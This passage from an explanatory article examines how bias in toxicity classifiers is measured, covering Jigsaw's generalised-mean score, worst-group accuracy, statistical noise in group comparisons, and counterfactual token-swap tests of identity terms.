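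Do (2019), in a bachelor's thesis about entering the competition, reproduces the formula. Let *m* with a subscript *s* be one of the three AUCs for identity *s*, and let *N* be the number of identities. The generalised mean is:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. The further *p* falls below 1, the more the lowest values count, and as *p* goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest value. Jigsaw set *p* to -5 to encourage competitors to improve their models for the identities with the worst results. That is a reason for choosing a negative exponent, but not for choosing -5 in particular.

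The final score gives equal weight to the overall AUC and the three generalised means:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,AUC_{\text{overall}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,M_{-5}(\text{Subgroup}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,M_{-5}(\text{BPSN}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,M_{-5}(\text{BNSP})$$

The combined score doesn't use the AEGs, so it doesn't penalise a classifier for scoring harmless comments about a group too high, as long as toxic comments still score higher.

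More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Conversation AI, and the winners used BERT models and weighted the training data by identity. The scores were close together. CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) gives 0.947 for 4th place, 0.942 for 208th, 0.934 for 1,034th and 0.911 for 2,111th. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean less bias, because a better language model can raise all four parts of the score at once. The score is also easy to mistake for accuracy, which no part of the formula measures. Do's thesis calls its best entry's score of 0.930 an accuracy of 93 percent.

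### How much one bad group counts

Suppose a classifier has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.70 for the ninth. The result depends on the exponent:

| Way of averaging | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 0.922 |
| Generalised mean, *p* = -1 | 0.914 |
| Generalised mean, *p* = -5 | 0.888 |
| Generalised mean, *p* = -20 | 0.781 |
| Minimum | 0.70 |

Jigsaw's choice is much closer to the ordinary average than to the minimum. Its effect on incentives is larger than the table suggests, though. To see how much a small improvement for one identity is worth, raise both sides of the definition to the power *p* and differentiate:

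$$p\,M^{p-1}\,dM = \frac{1}{N}\,p\,m_s^{\,p-1}\,dm_s \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial M}{\partial m_s} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{M}{m_s}\right)^{1-p}$$

With *p* = -5, the exponent on the right is 6. Improving the worst group's AUC by 0.01 raises the generalised mean by about 0.0046, while the same improvement for one of the other groups raises it by 0.0007. The ratio between these two effects is (0.95/0.70)⁶, or about 6.2. In an ordinary average, either improvement would add 0.0011.

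If the other three parts of the final score are all 0.95, the bad group lowers the score from 0.95 to about 0.935, a loss of only 0.015. Even if the classifier did no better than chance for that group, with a BPSN AUC of 0.5, the loss would be 0.054. Another classifier with the same bad group could make up the 0.015 by scoring about 0.02 higher on each of the other three parts.

In the competition, a drop of 0.015 would have taken the 4th-placed entry from 0.947 to 0.932, the score of the entry in 1,649th place. Outside a competition, 0.935 looks like a good result because there aren't thousands of other entries to compare it with.

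When groups differ only moderately, the exponent hardly matters. A useful approximation for *p* = -5 is:

$$M_{-5} \approx \text{average} - \frac{3 \times \text{variance between groups}}{\text{average}}$$

For the six BPSN AUCs given earlier for Surana's first model, the ordinary average is 0.827 and the generalised mean is 0.817.

The generalised mean is far more sensitive to extreme failures than the ordinary average. On the template sentences, TOXICITY@1 had very low BPSN AUCs for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian", but at least 0.93 for the other 17 terms that Borkan and colleagues list. The ordinary average of the 20 values is 0.925, but the generalised mean is 0.71. With TOXICITY@6, the generalised mean rises to 0.98, which fairly reflects how much the correction helped on those sentences.

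The generalised mean also depends on which groups are included. The test set had 50 terms, but the paper reports only the 20 with the worst results. If TOXICITY@1 scored a perfect 1 on each of the other 30, including them would raise its generalised mean from 0.71 to 0.81, even though its scores for harmless sentences with "gay" would not change.

### What the score leaves out

The formula treats all identities alike, so the score would not change if the group at 0.70 were white people instead of Muslims. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used the formula in *HateXplain* on about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Their best model had a generalised mean of 0.807 for the Subgroup AUC, but only about 0.7 for posts about Asians. They advise researchers to look at the results for individual communities.

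The final score also hides the direction of the errors. A BPSN AUC of 0.70 for one group lowers the score as much as a BNSP AUC of 0.70 would, although the first points to false positives and the second to false negatives. A correction that replaces one problem with the other can therefore seem to achieve little or nothing. Surana's reweighted model did this for comments about white people, and in the competition's formula its higher BPSN AUC and lower BNSP AUC would at least partly cancel out.

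Reporting the three generalised means separately, as Mathew and colleagues do, avoids this. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a model to focus on the words that human annotators marked as evidence of hate. Its generalised mean is higher than that of the best *HateXplain* model for the BNSP AUC (0.835 against 0.763), but lower for the BPSN AUC (0.718 against 0.745) and the Subgroup AUC (0.714 against 0.807). The new model is better at ranking hateful posts about a group above harmless posts about others, but worse at the other two comparisons. Averaging the three means would show only a small decline, from 0.772 to 0.756.

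Three separate means still don't show whether the same group scores low on all three metrics. Suppose one classifier has a Subgroup AUC of 0.70 for Muslims, a BPSN AUC of 0.70 for gay people and a BNSP AUC of 0.70 for Jews, while another has 0.70 on all three for Muslims. If every other value is 0.95, both classifiers get a final score of 0.904.

Comments that mention more than one identity cause a different problem. Suppose 1,000 harmless comments mention women and 300 mention black people, including 50 about black women that count in both groups. If the BPSN AUC is 0.60 for those 50 and 0.97 for the rest, it is still about 0.95 for all the comments about women and 0.91 for all those about black people. The classifier's failure on comments about black women hardly affects either value. Overlap can also make a classifier seem biased against Christians when it is reacting to the word "gay",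 because many harmless comments about Christians and gay marriage belong to both subgroups.

A low generalised mean doesn't prove that a classifier is biased. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), which adopted the formula soon after the competition, interprets a low value as bias toward one or more identities. But a classifier with an AUC of 0.888 for all nine identities gets the same generalised mean as the one with eight at 0.95 and one at 0.70. Dixon and colleagues define unintended bias as a difference in performance, so the first classifier has none by their definition.

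### Averages, gaps and minimums

Other summaries rank the same classifiers differently:

| Summary | Eight groups at 0.95, one at 0.70 | All nine at 0.888 | All nine at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.70 |
| Generalised mean, *p* = -5 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.888 | 0.70 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of distances from the average | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

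The last two rows measure only inequality. *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) recommends the first of them, the AUC Gap, for models used in education. It is the difference between the highest and lowest AUC of any subgroup. The AUC Gap is easy to understand and works with any number of groups, but a classifier that does equally badly on every group gets a perfect score. It also compares AUCs computed within each group, so it cannot detect a classifier that scores all comments about one group too high.

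An ordinary average has the opposite weakness, because one low AUC barely changes it. AMI, a shared task on detecting misogyny at the Italian evaluation campaign EVALITA, used such an average in 2020. According to AMI EVALITA 2020's *Evaluation Metrics*, half of the score was the AUC on real data. The other half combined the Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs of each identity term on synthetic sentences, with no extra weight for low values. The printed formula divides the sum of these AUCs by the number of terms, which would give a perfect classifier a score of 2. The organisers presumably meant to divide by three times that number. With that correction and nine terms, a single AUC of 0.70 among values of 0.95 would lower the score by less than 0.005, about a third of the drop under Jigsaw's formula.

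If the synthetic sentences are balanced across terms, the average BPSN and BNSP AUCs must also be equal, as they are in the template results of Attanasio and colleagues. The score therefore counts the same comparisons twice.

Worst-group accuracy is at the other extreme, counting only the group with the lowest result. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data that differ from their training data, includes Civil Comments but replaces Jigsaw's composite score with this measure for simplicity. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, describes the calculation. Eight identities and two labels give 16 overlapping sets, such as toxic comments about women and harmless comments about Muslims, and the score is the lowest accuracy on any set.

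With ordinary training, the *WILDS* model classified 92.2 percent of all comments correctly but only 56.0 percent of those in its worst set. Group DRO, which trains the model to do better on whichever group it currently handles worst, raised accuracy on the worst set to 70.0 percent. A composite score that combined all the sets would have made the original problem look much smaller.

Worst-group accuracy can also be more informative than the generalised mean if researchers name the set, because readers can then see which group is affected and the direction of the error. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, the lowest accuracy was 44.0 percent, for harmless comments labelled as mentioning black people, so the model flagged 56 percent of them as toxic.

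The disadvantage is that accuracy depends on a threshold, so a developer can raise accuracy on the worst set by moving the threshold, without making the classifier better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found that on Civil Comments the *WILDS* measure mostly reflects how often a model answers "toxic". Their version averages each group's accuracy on toxic comments with its accuracy on harmless ones (its balanced accuracy), then takes the minimum over groups. Flagging fewer comments raises a group's balanced accuracy only if the gain on harmless comments exceeds the loss on toxic ones.

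### When the worst group is a matter of chance

Every AUC and error rate is an estimate from a limited number of comments, and some estimates will be low by chance. Any summary based on the lowest value, or on differences between values, will reflect some of this noise.

Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 20 percent for each of nine groups, and the test set has 100 harmless comments about each group. The standard error of each estimated rate is 4 percentage points. On average, the highest and lowest estimates will be about 12 points apart, and the distances of all nine estimates from their average will add up to about 27 points, although the true value of both figures is 0.

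Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of group differences, including the gap between the highest and lowest value and the average distance from the mean. All six exaggerated the true differences. For the variance between groups, they derived the size of the exaggeration. If group *k* has an estimate *Y*, a true value *μ* and a standard error *σ*, each with subscript *k*, and there are *K* groups, then on average:

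$$\text{variance of the } Y_k = \text{variance of the } \mu_k + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Subtracting the last term corrects this. In the example, the estimated false positive rates have an average variance of 0.0016, which is the square of their standard error, so subtracting that square leaves 0. The same correction would work for AUCs if their standard errors are known.

Researchers often compute confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test set and recalculates the result. Each new sample adds noise to estimates that are already noisy, so the intervals need a further correction. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of equal size with no true differences. Even with the correction above, the 95 percent bootstrap intervals did not contain the true variance in any of 1,000 simulations. With a second correction for the noise from resampling,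 the intervals contained it in 99.7 percent of simulations. They derived the second correction for proportions such as false positive rates, so it can't be applied to AUCs unchanged.

They also tested a model that predicts people's incomes from census data. Based on the uncorrected intervals, the share of high earners it identified appeared to differ by race and by age. With both corrections, the intervals included zero, so the data were compatible with no difference. Some of the groups were too small to tell whether the model treated them equally.

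The generalised mean is much less sensitive to noise than the minimum. Suppose the true AUC is 0.95 for all nine identities and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.03. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 0.045 too low, while the approximation above puts the generalised mean only about 0.003 too low. This is a good reason to prefer the generalised mean for comparing models, even though it understates how badly one group can fare.

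Marchenko and Somov show how noise can distort a comparison based on the minimum. They had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, classify comments from Civil Comments with an original prompt and 36 alternatives. The test set had about 200 toxic and 200 harmless comments for each of eight identities. The best prompt raised the lowest balanced accuracy among the eight identities by 1.9 percentage points. But if none of the 36 prompts had been better than the original, the best of them would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average by chance.

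The minimum can also hide a real improvement. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy by 6.1 points for Amharic, which had scored lowest. German's score then fell slightly, by an amount within the range of chance, and became the new minimum. As a result, the reported gain in the minimum was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Tracking the language that scored lowest at the start would have shown the 6.1-point gain.

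### How many comments are enough?

Researchers often deal with noise by leaving out small groups, and 100 is a common minimum, though they count different things. Borkan and colleagues report results on short comments only for identities with more than 100 such comments, while *Fisher-Glass Learning* requires 100 comments for each combination of identity and label.

The second rule is much stricter. If 10 of a group's 100 comments are toxic, an estimated Subgroup AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.07. With 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments, the standard error is about 0.02. Mathew and colleagues required a community to appear in at least 100 posts across the whole dataset, but only a tenth of the posts went into the test set. A community that barely qualified would have about ten test posts, toxic and harmless combined, and its AUC would be nearly meaningless.

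Without a minimum group size, one tiny group can make the generalised mean 0 or undefined. Intel's public code for the measures requires only that a group have at least one toxic and one harmless comment. If a group has exactly one of each and the harmless one scores higher, its Subgroup AUC is 0. Raising 0 to the power of -5 gives infinity, and the generalised mean for all groups becomes 0. If a group has no toxic comments, the code returns "not a number" for that group, and the overall mean is undefined.

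Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised, because nobody then checks how the model treats them. *WILDS* tripled the size of the test set and merged some identities, but still dropped the group for mental illness because it had too little data. Jigsaw's competition kept that group but left out transgender people. If its final test set resembled the released data, about 135 comments mentioned transgender people, and roughly 29 of those were toxic. That is too few for a precise AUC, but enough to reveal a failure as severe as the one TOXICITY@1 showed on "homosexual". It would be better to report such groups separately, with wide margins of error, than to omit them.

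### The formula in a benchmark for AI agents

The competition is now also a test for AI systems that build machine-learning models. OpenAI's MLE-bench gives such systems 75 past Kaggle competitions and grades their entries automatically. Kaggle does not release its hidden test sets, so the benchmark divides the public training data into new training and test sets.

MLE-bench's grading script, in a copy from February 2026, uses Jigsaw's nine identities, exponent and weights, but first converts every submitted score to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Each AUC is then the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate at that threshold, as in Muschelli's formula. The benchmark's list of known problems does not include this conversion.

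The change makes the score depend on the 0.5 threshold. Suppose a model catches 60 percent of toxic comments at that threshold and flags 3 percent of harmless ones. Its overall AUC in this script is 0.785, however well it ranks the comments. If the AI system raised all the scores without changing their order, so that the model caught 90 percent of toxic comments and flagged 12 percent of harmless ones at the same threshold, the AUC would rise to 0.89. Kaggle's version of the formula would give both submissions the same score. An entry that did well on Kaggle could therefore do much worse under this script, and comparing its result from this script with the human leaderboard would be misleading.

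## How do token-swap tests work, and when should a swap leave the score unchanged?

A token-swap test can show whether a classifier reacts to the identity term itself, because it changes only that term. A low BPSN AUC on real comments can't show this. If a harmless comment's score falls from 0.7 to 0.2 when "straight" replaces "gay", the change of word caused the drop. But the drop is evidence of unintended bias only if both versions should get the same score, and deciding whether they should is the hardest part of the method.

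### The counterfactual token fairness gap

Garg and colleagues start with a list of identity terms. They take every pair of terms on the list and, wherever one of the two appears in a comment, replace it with the other. Each altered version is a counterfactual of the original comment. If *f*(*x*) is the score of comment *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the set of its counterfactuals, then the counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap of the comment is the average absolute change in score:

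$$\text{CTF gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The gap for a test set is the average over all comments that have at least one counterfactual. The researchers also define a stricter pass-or-fail condition, in which no swap may change any score by more than a chosen tolerance *ε*:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

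Their baseline model gave these scores to five versions of "Some people are ...". The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Term | Score | CTF gap starting from this version | Score minus the average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.780 | +0.780 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.390 | +0.130 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.345 | -0.095 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.405 | -0.395 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.420 | -0.420 |

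Replacing "gay" with each of the other four terms changes the score by 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, an average gap of 0.78. The average gap is larger for "straight" (0.42) than for "Muslim" (0.39), although the sentence is harmless and its score is sensible with "straight" (0.02) but too high with "Muslim" (0.46). The gap ignores the direction of each change, so it can't show which term the classifier scores too high. The last column keeps the direction and suggests that the classifier overscores "gay" and, to a lesser extent, "Muslim".

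Averaging over a long list of terms can also hide a large effect from one term. Suppose a classifier treats 34 of 35 terms alike but adds 0.9 to the score whenever the last one appears. The gap is 0.9 for a sentence with that term and about 0.03 for a sentence with any other. If the test set contains each term equally often, the overall gap is about 0.05.

### Changing a word and changing a person

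The idea of a counterfactual test comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, but their version is more demanding. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how a protected attribute, such as race, and unobserved background factors produce the other things known about a person. Consider a person with attribute value *a* and other known characteristics *x*, and write *Ŷ* with a subscript for the prediction that this person would get if the attribute had the value in the subscript. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every possible result *y* and every other value *a′* of the attribute:

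$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

The left side is the probability of the prediction for a person as they are, and the right side is its probability if the same person had a different value of the attribute. To calculate the right side, one infers the person's background factors from what is known about them, sets the attribute to its new value, and then recalculates everything the attribute influences.

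A token swap changes the identity term but not the other details that might differ if the person's identity were different. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively or have more accidents. Changing only the race on an application and leaving the car red wouldn't change the price, so a swap test would find nothing wrong. But in the causal model, the same driver with a different race would be less likely to own a red car and would probably pay less, so the pricing is unfair.

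The group a comment discusses also influences the comment's other words. Garg and colleagues note that the counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", but swapping one word produces "Jews go to church". Their method in effect assumes that the identity term doesn't influence the rest of the text. Replacing a word is at least a well-defined change, whereas social scientists doubt that anyone can meaningfully imagine changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same.

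### What Garg and colleagues found

The researchers trained convolutional neural networks, which detect short patterns of words, on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Of the 50 terms on Dixon and colleagues' list, they used 35 in their corrections and held out 12 to check whether the corrections carried over to other words. They used the remaining three, which have two words each, only for evaluation. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results. The test comments came from a different internet forum and had at most ten words or punctuation marks, because a swap is more likely to make sense in a short comment.

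The table shows the CTF gaps for three attempted corrections. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the model cannot tell which group a comment mentions. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with swapped terms and the original labels. Logit pairing penalises the model during training if it scores a comment and its swapped copy differently. The table shows logit pairing at its strongest setting.

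| Model | Harmless comments, 35 training terms | Harmless comments, held-out terms | Toxic comments, 35 training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

All the models had an overall AUC between 0.962 and 0.964, so the AUC did not reveal these differences. Logit pairing removed almost the entire gap for the training terms but only about a sixth of it for the held-out terms, and blindness hardly helped with the held-out terms. A developer who tests a correction on the same words used to make it will therefore greatly overestimate its effect. Augmentation had little effect even on the training terms, and on harmless template sentences it increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

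### Equal scores can be equally wrong

The blind model has a gap of zero by design, since swapping one training term for another does not change what it sees. Its scores for the five sentences show why this isn't enough:

| Some people are ... | Baseline | Blindness | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
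| Christian (held out) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the baseline flags only the sentence with "gay", while the blind model flags four of the five. "Some people are straight" scores 0.02 with the baseline and 0.61 with the blind model. The blind model has apparently learned to treat the placeholder itself as a sign of toxicity, since it scores the placeholder alone at 0.54. Logit pairing also has a gap near zero, but all its scores are low, as they should be for these sentences.

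The CTF gap doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes because it doesn't use the correct labels. A classifier that gave every comment a score of 0.9 would also have a gap of zero. The gap therefore needs to be reported with the scores or with the false positive rate on the same sentences. Testing words that the correction did not cover also helps. The blind model's average gap over all five sentences is 0.18, entirely because it did not replace "Christian".

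Hiding identity terms also leaves related phrases in place. If the word "gay" is hidden, a model may still score comments containing "same-sex marriage" too high. Kusner and colleagues likewise object to simply removing race from an insurer's data, because the colour of the car would still partly indicate race.

### When two versions deserve different scores

"That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual. If 60 percent of readers objected to the first sentence and 5 percent to the second, toxicity scores of 0.60 and 0.05 would both be accurate. Forcing the scores to match would make the classifier miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence.

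A swap can also change a comment's meaning when the comment relies on a stereotype. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, give the example of calling a Muslim a terrorist because of their religion. Replacing "Muslim" with "Jew" removes the stereotype that gives the sentence much of its force.

Deciding which pairs should get equal scores is partly a decision about which reader reactions a classifier should reproduce. If many readers objected to "Some people are gay" out of prejudice, most developers would still want it to score the same as "Some people are straight". Garg and colleagues say that which pairs should score equally depends on the task and on the cultural sensitivities of the people it serves, and that this makes it hard to define a perfect set of swaps.

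One practical approach is to run token-swap tests on harmless and toxic comments separately and concentrate on the harmless ones. Suppose a sentence is an insult when it names one particular group and harmless when it names any of 34 others. A perfect classifier scores the insult at 0.9 and the other versions at 0.1. Starting from a harmless version, only one of the 34 swaps changes the score, so the average gap is 0.8/34, or about 0.02. Starting from the insult, every swap changes the score, so the average gap is 0.8. A classifier that makes no mistakes can therefore have a large gap on toxic comments.

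The baseline's results fit this explanation. On template sentences, where each version is equally toxic by design, its gap was smaller for toxic sentences (0.061) than for harmless ones (0.180). On the forum comments, the gap was larger for toxic comments (0.241) than for harmless ones (0.140). Asymmetric pairs may account for some of the 0.241, but the toxic forum comments may also have been milder than the toxic templates, which would leave more room for the identity term to affect the score.

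Testing only harmless comments requires toxicity labels, which a swap test otherwise doesn't need. Some harmless comments also have asymmetric counterfactuals, as when a swap turns "black power" into "white power". And a test limited to harmless comments can't reveal abuse that the classifier misses. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* swapped seven groups in 325 templates that count as hateful whichever group they name. Depending on the language model, 0.9 to 10.5 percent of these templates got different verdicts for different groups. For the model with the highest rate, most failures were statements about women that it recognised as hateful when they named another group. Toxic sentences are worth testing too, as long as someone has checked that every version is equally toxic.

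### The insults that the corrected model missed

Reducing the CTF gap made the models worse at catching toxic comments that contain identity terms. To find out why, Garg and colleagues compared the baseline with the strongest version of logit pairing. The corrected model missed 83 such comments that the baseline had caught, and it caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual and that none of the 20 did. Those 27 misses are expected when a model is taught to ignore identity terms, because the identity term makes these comments toxic.

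The baseline may have caught some of the other 56 only because an identity term raised their scores. If an insult scores 0.4 on its wording and the word "gay" adds 0.3, the baseline flags it at a threshold of 0.5, but a model that ignores the word does not. The same increase would cause false positives on harmless comments. In that case, the site would need a lower threshold or a model that is better at recognising insults to catch these comments without the bias.

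The researchers also tried to spare asymmetric pairs by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned to represent all the identity terms in nearly the same way, so it could no longer distinguish them in insults either.

### Filtering out unsuitable swaps

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues discard asymmetric counterfactuals automatically by using GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to estimate how probable each version of a sentence is. They keep a swap only if the new sentence is at least as probable as the original. If a sentence about terrorism mentions Muslims, GPT-2 should assign a lower probability to most of the swapped versions, so the method discards them. It keeps many swaps for "You are a kind [identity] person".

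*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021), a later paper by the same researchers, tested this method on posts from Gab, with the researchers serving as annotators. For 500 posts in which the original term was the most probable of 77, they had to guess the missing term from four options. They were right 75 percent of the time, against 25 percent for random guesses, which suggests that these posts were specific to one group. In a second test, they chose which of two swaps better preserved the sentence. They agreed with GPT-2 in only 63 percent of cases, against 50 percent by chance.

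Another risk is that the filter depends on GPT-2's stereotypes. It might discard most swaps for a harmless sentence such as "The police released the Muslim man after the terrorism alert". If a classifier scored this sentence too high because of the word "Muslim", the test would then not detect the bias, even though such contexts are where it is most likely.

The two papers also differ on what counts as a good result for asymmetric pairs. The 2020 paper calls for a larger gap on them than on symmetric pairs, while the 2021 paper treats a smaller gap as better on both. In the 2020 experiment, the baseline's gap was 0.43 on symmetric pairs and 0.50 on asymmetric ones, while the model trained with the filter had a gap of 0.04 on each. That model did better on symmetric pairs but had not learned to treat the two kinds differently.

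### Swaps that make no sense

Even when neither version is offensive, a swap can produce an unnatural sentence. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church becoming a statue of Vishnu in a church. Replacing only the first pronoun in "He and his friends" gives "She and his friends", where "his" seems to refer to someone else. If the score changes, the reason could be the identity term or the odd wording.

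Words with several meanings cause worse errors. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of generating swaps. One method changed "iemand zwart maken", a Dutch idiom for discrediting someone that literally means "to make someone black", to the incoherent "iemand wit maken" ("to make someone white"). Other swaps changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina" and "coming out as female" to "coming out as young". Dutch adjectives also change endings to match the noun, so even a sensible replacement can be ungrammatical.

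Many comments contain several identity terms, and changing only one may not show how the classifier scores a combination of them. In Lohia's example, "History of our nation only started when the white man arrived", single swaps produce "the black man" and "the white woman", but not "the black woman". His method changes the terms individually and in combination, then filters the results with a grammar checker and language models.

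Lohia compared the methods by flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one swap changes the classification. On Jigsaw toxicity data, a simple classifier had a flip rate of 3.11 percent with single swaps and 4.38 percent with combinations. The rate rose from 4.47 to 6.83 percent for race terms and from 2.37 to 5.62 percent for nationality terms.

This increase doesn't show that the combined swaps are better, because the method includes all the single swaps and adds more, and one changed verdict is enough for a text to count. If every swap had an independent 1 percent chance of changing the verdict, 5 percent of texts with five swaps would count, as would 18 percent of texts with 20. Some of the word pairs should also change the score. The disability list replaces "treated" with "mistreated" and "care" with "neglect", and the religion list replaces "god" with "devil". A classifier that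 changes its score after these swaps may be scoring the sentences correctly.

### Names, disabilities and the direction of a change

Comparing every version with a neutral one shows which terms raise the score. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, did this with the names of controversial celebrities and politicians. They took 1,000 real comments from each of four sources, including Reddit and Facebook, and replaced a "he" or "she" in each with one name after another. If *x* is the original comment and *x* with a subscript *n* is the version with name *n*, their three measures of the scores are:

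$$\text{score sensitivity}(n) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[f(x_n) - f(x)\big]$$

$$\text{score deviation} = \text{average over } x \text{ of the standard deviation of } f(x_n) \text{ across names}$$

$$\text{score range} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[\max_n f(x_n) - \min_n f(x_n)\big]$$

Score sensitivity can be positive or negative. On the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, while others lowered it by almost 0.02. The score deviation was between 0.022 and 0.025 on all four sources, and the score range was between 0.103 and 0.118. The range looks worse partly because it uses only the names with the highest and lowest scores for each comment, so adding names to the list can increase it but never reduce it.

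Small changes in score can still change many verdicts. At each threshold, Prabhakaran and colleagues took the comments flagged in at least one version, with the pronoun or with the name, and calculated the share flagged in only one. Averaged over names, this share was between 10 and 40 percent, depending on the threshold. They take this to mean that roughly 10 to 40 percent of flagged comments could change their label, but the measure counts changes in both directions. If a classifier flags ten comments with the pronoun and ten with the name, and eight are the same, then 12 comments are flagged in at least one version. Four of those 12 change label, or 33 percent, but only two of the original ten, or 20 percent, are no longer flagged.

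They also found that comments with higher original scores changed less, with a correlation of -0.48. An obvious insult scores high whoever it names, so a test set full of them can make even a biased classifier look fair. Results from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. Swapping names can also produce asymmetric pairs, where the score should change, such as "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi".

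Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, used the same approach with 56 phrases for people with disabilities. Perspective's scores for short sentences varied widely:

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
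| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

The effect was much smaller in 1,000 sentences from Reddit than in the table. Replacing a pronoun with a phrase that disability guidelines recommend, such as "a person with dyslexia", raised the score by 0.007 on average. Phrases that the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Recommended phrases for some types of disability had larger effects than the 0.007 average, but most of the difference from the table probably comes from the sentences, because a longer comment gives the classifier more context than "I am a deaf person" does. Short test sentences are therefore useful for detecting whether a classifier reacts to a word, but not for estimating how much the word affects scores on a real site.

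The result for discouraged phrases is also harder to interpret. People often use "insane" as an insult, so part of the 0.057 may be justified. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that sorting phrases into two groups oversimplifies social norms and that people with disabilities should have more say in it. *Automated Ableism* (2023), a later study by Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, found statistically significant bias against people with disabilities in two versions of the public model Toxic-BERT.

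### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models can rewrite a whole comment so that the other words fit the new identity. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) gave Google's LaMDA harmless comments from Civil Comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In a comment about whether Muslim women have to wear headscarves, the model changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the Muslim woman to a Jewish man. It also changed "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed", a substitution that a list of identity terms would not have produced.

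The researchers generated up to 16 versions of each comment, picked one with automatic filters and rated it themselves. They counted a version as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same toxicity label as the original and had a similar enough meaning. For 200 comments about Islam, they compared this method with simpler ones, then measured how much the good versions changed Perspective's score.

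| Method | Good versions | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words about Islam with words about Christianity | 84.5% | -0.08 |
| Rewrite with a language model | 62.3% | -0.15 |
| Delete words about Islam | 33.0% | -0.17 |

The word list produced more usable sentences than the language model, but its swaps changed the score only about half as much. Fryer and colleagues suspect that Perspective raises the scores of comments that mention religion in general. If so, replacing Islam with Christianity would hide most of the problem, because both versions would score too high and a swap test detects only the difference between them.

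The three averages are not fully comparable because each covers only the comments where that method worked. Deletion succeeded mainly on easy sentences. A language model may also change more than the identity reference. In one comment it replaced "the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia, Qatar" with "the Democrats, Republicans, Supreme court", so a lower score could reflect the new subject instead of the missing reference to Islam.

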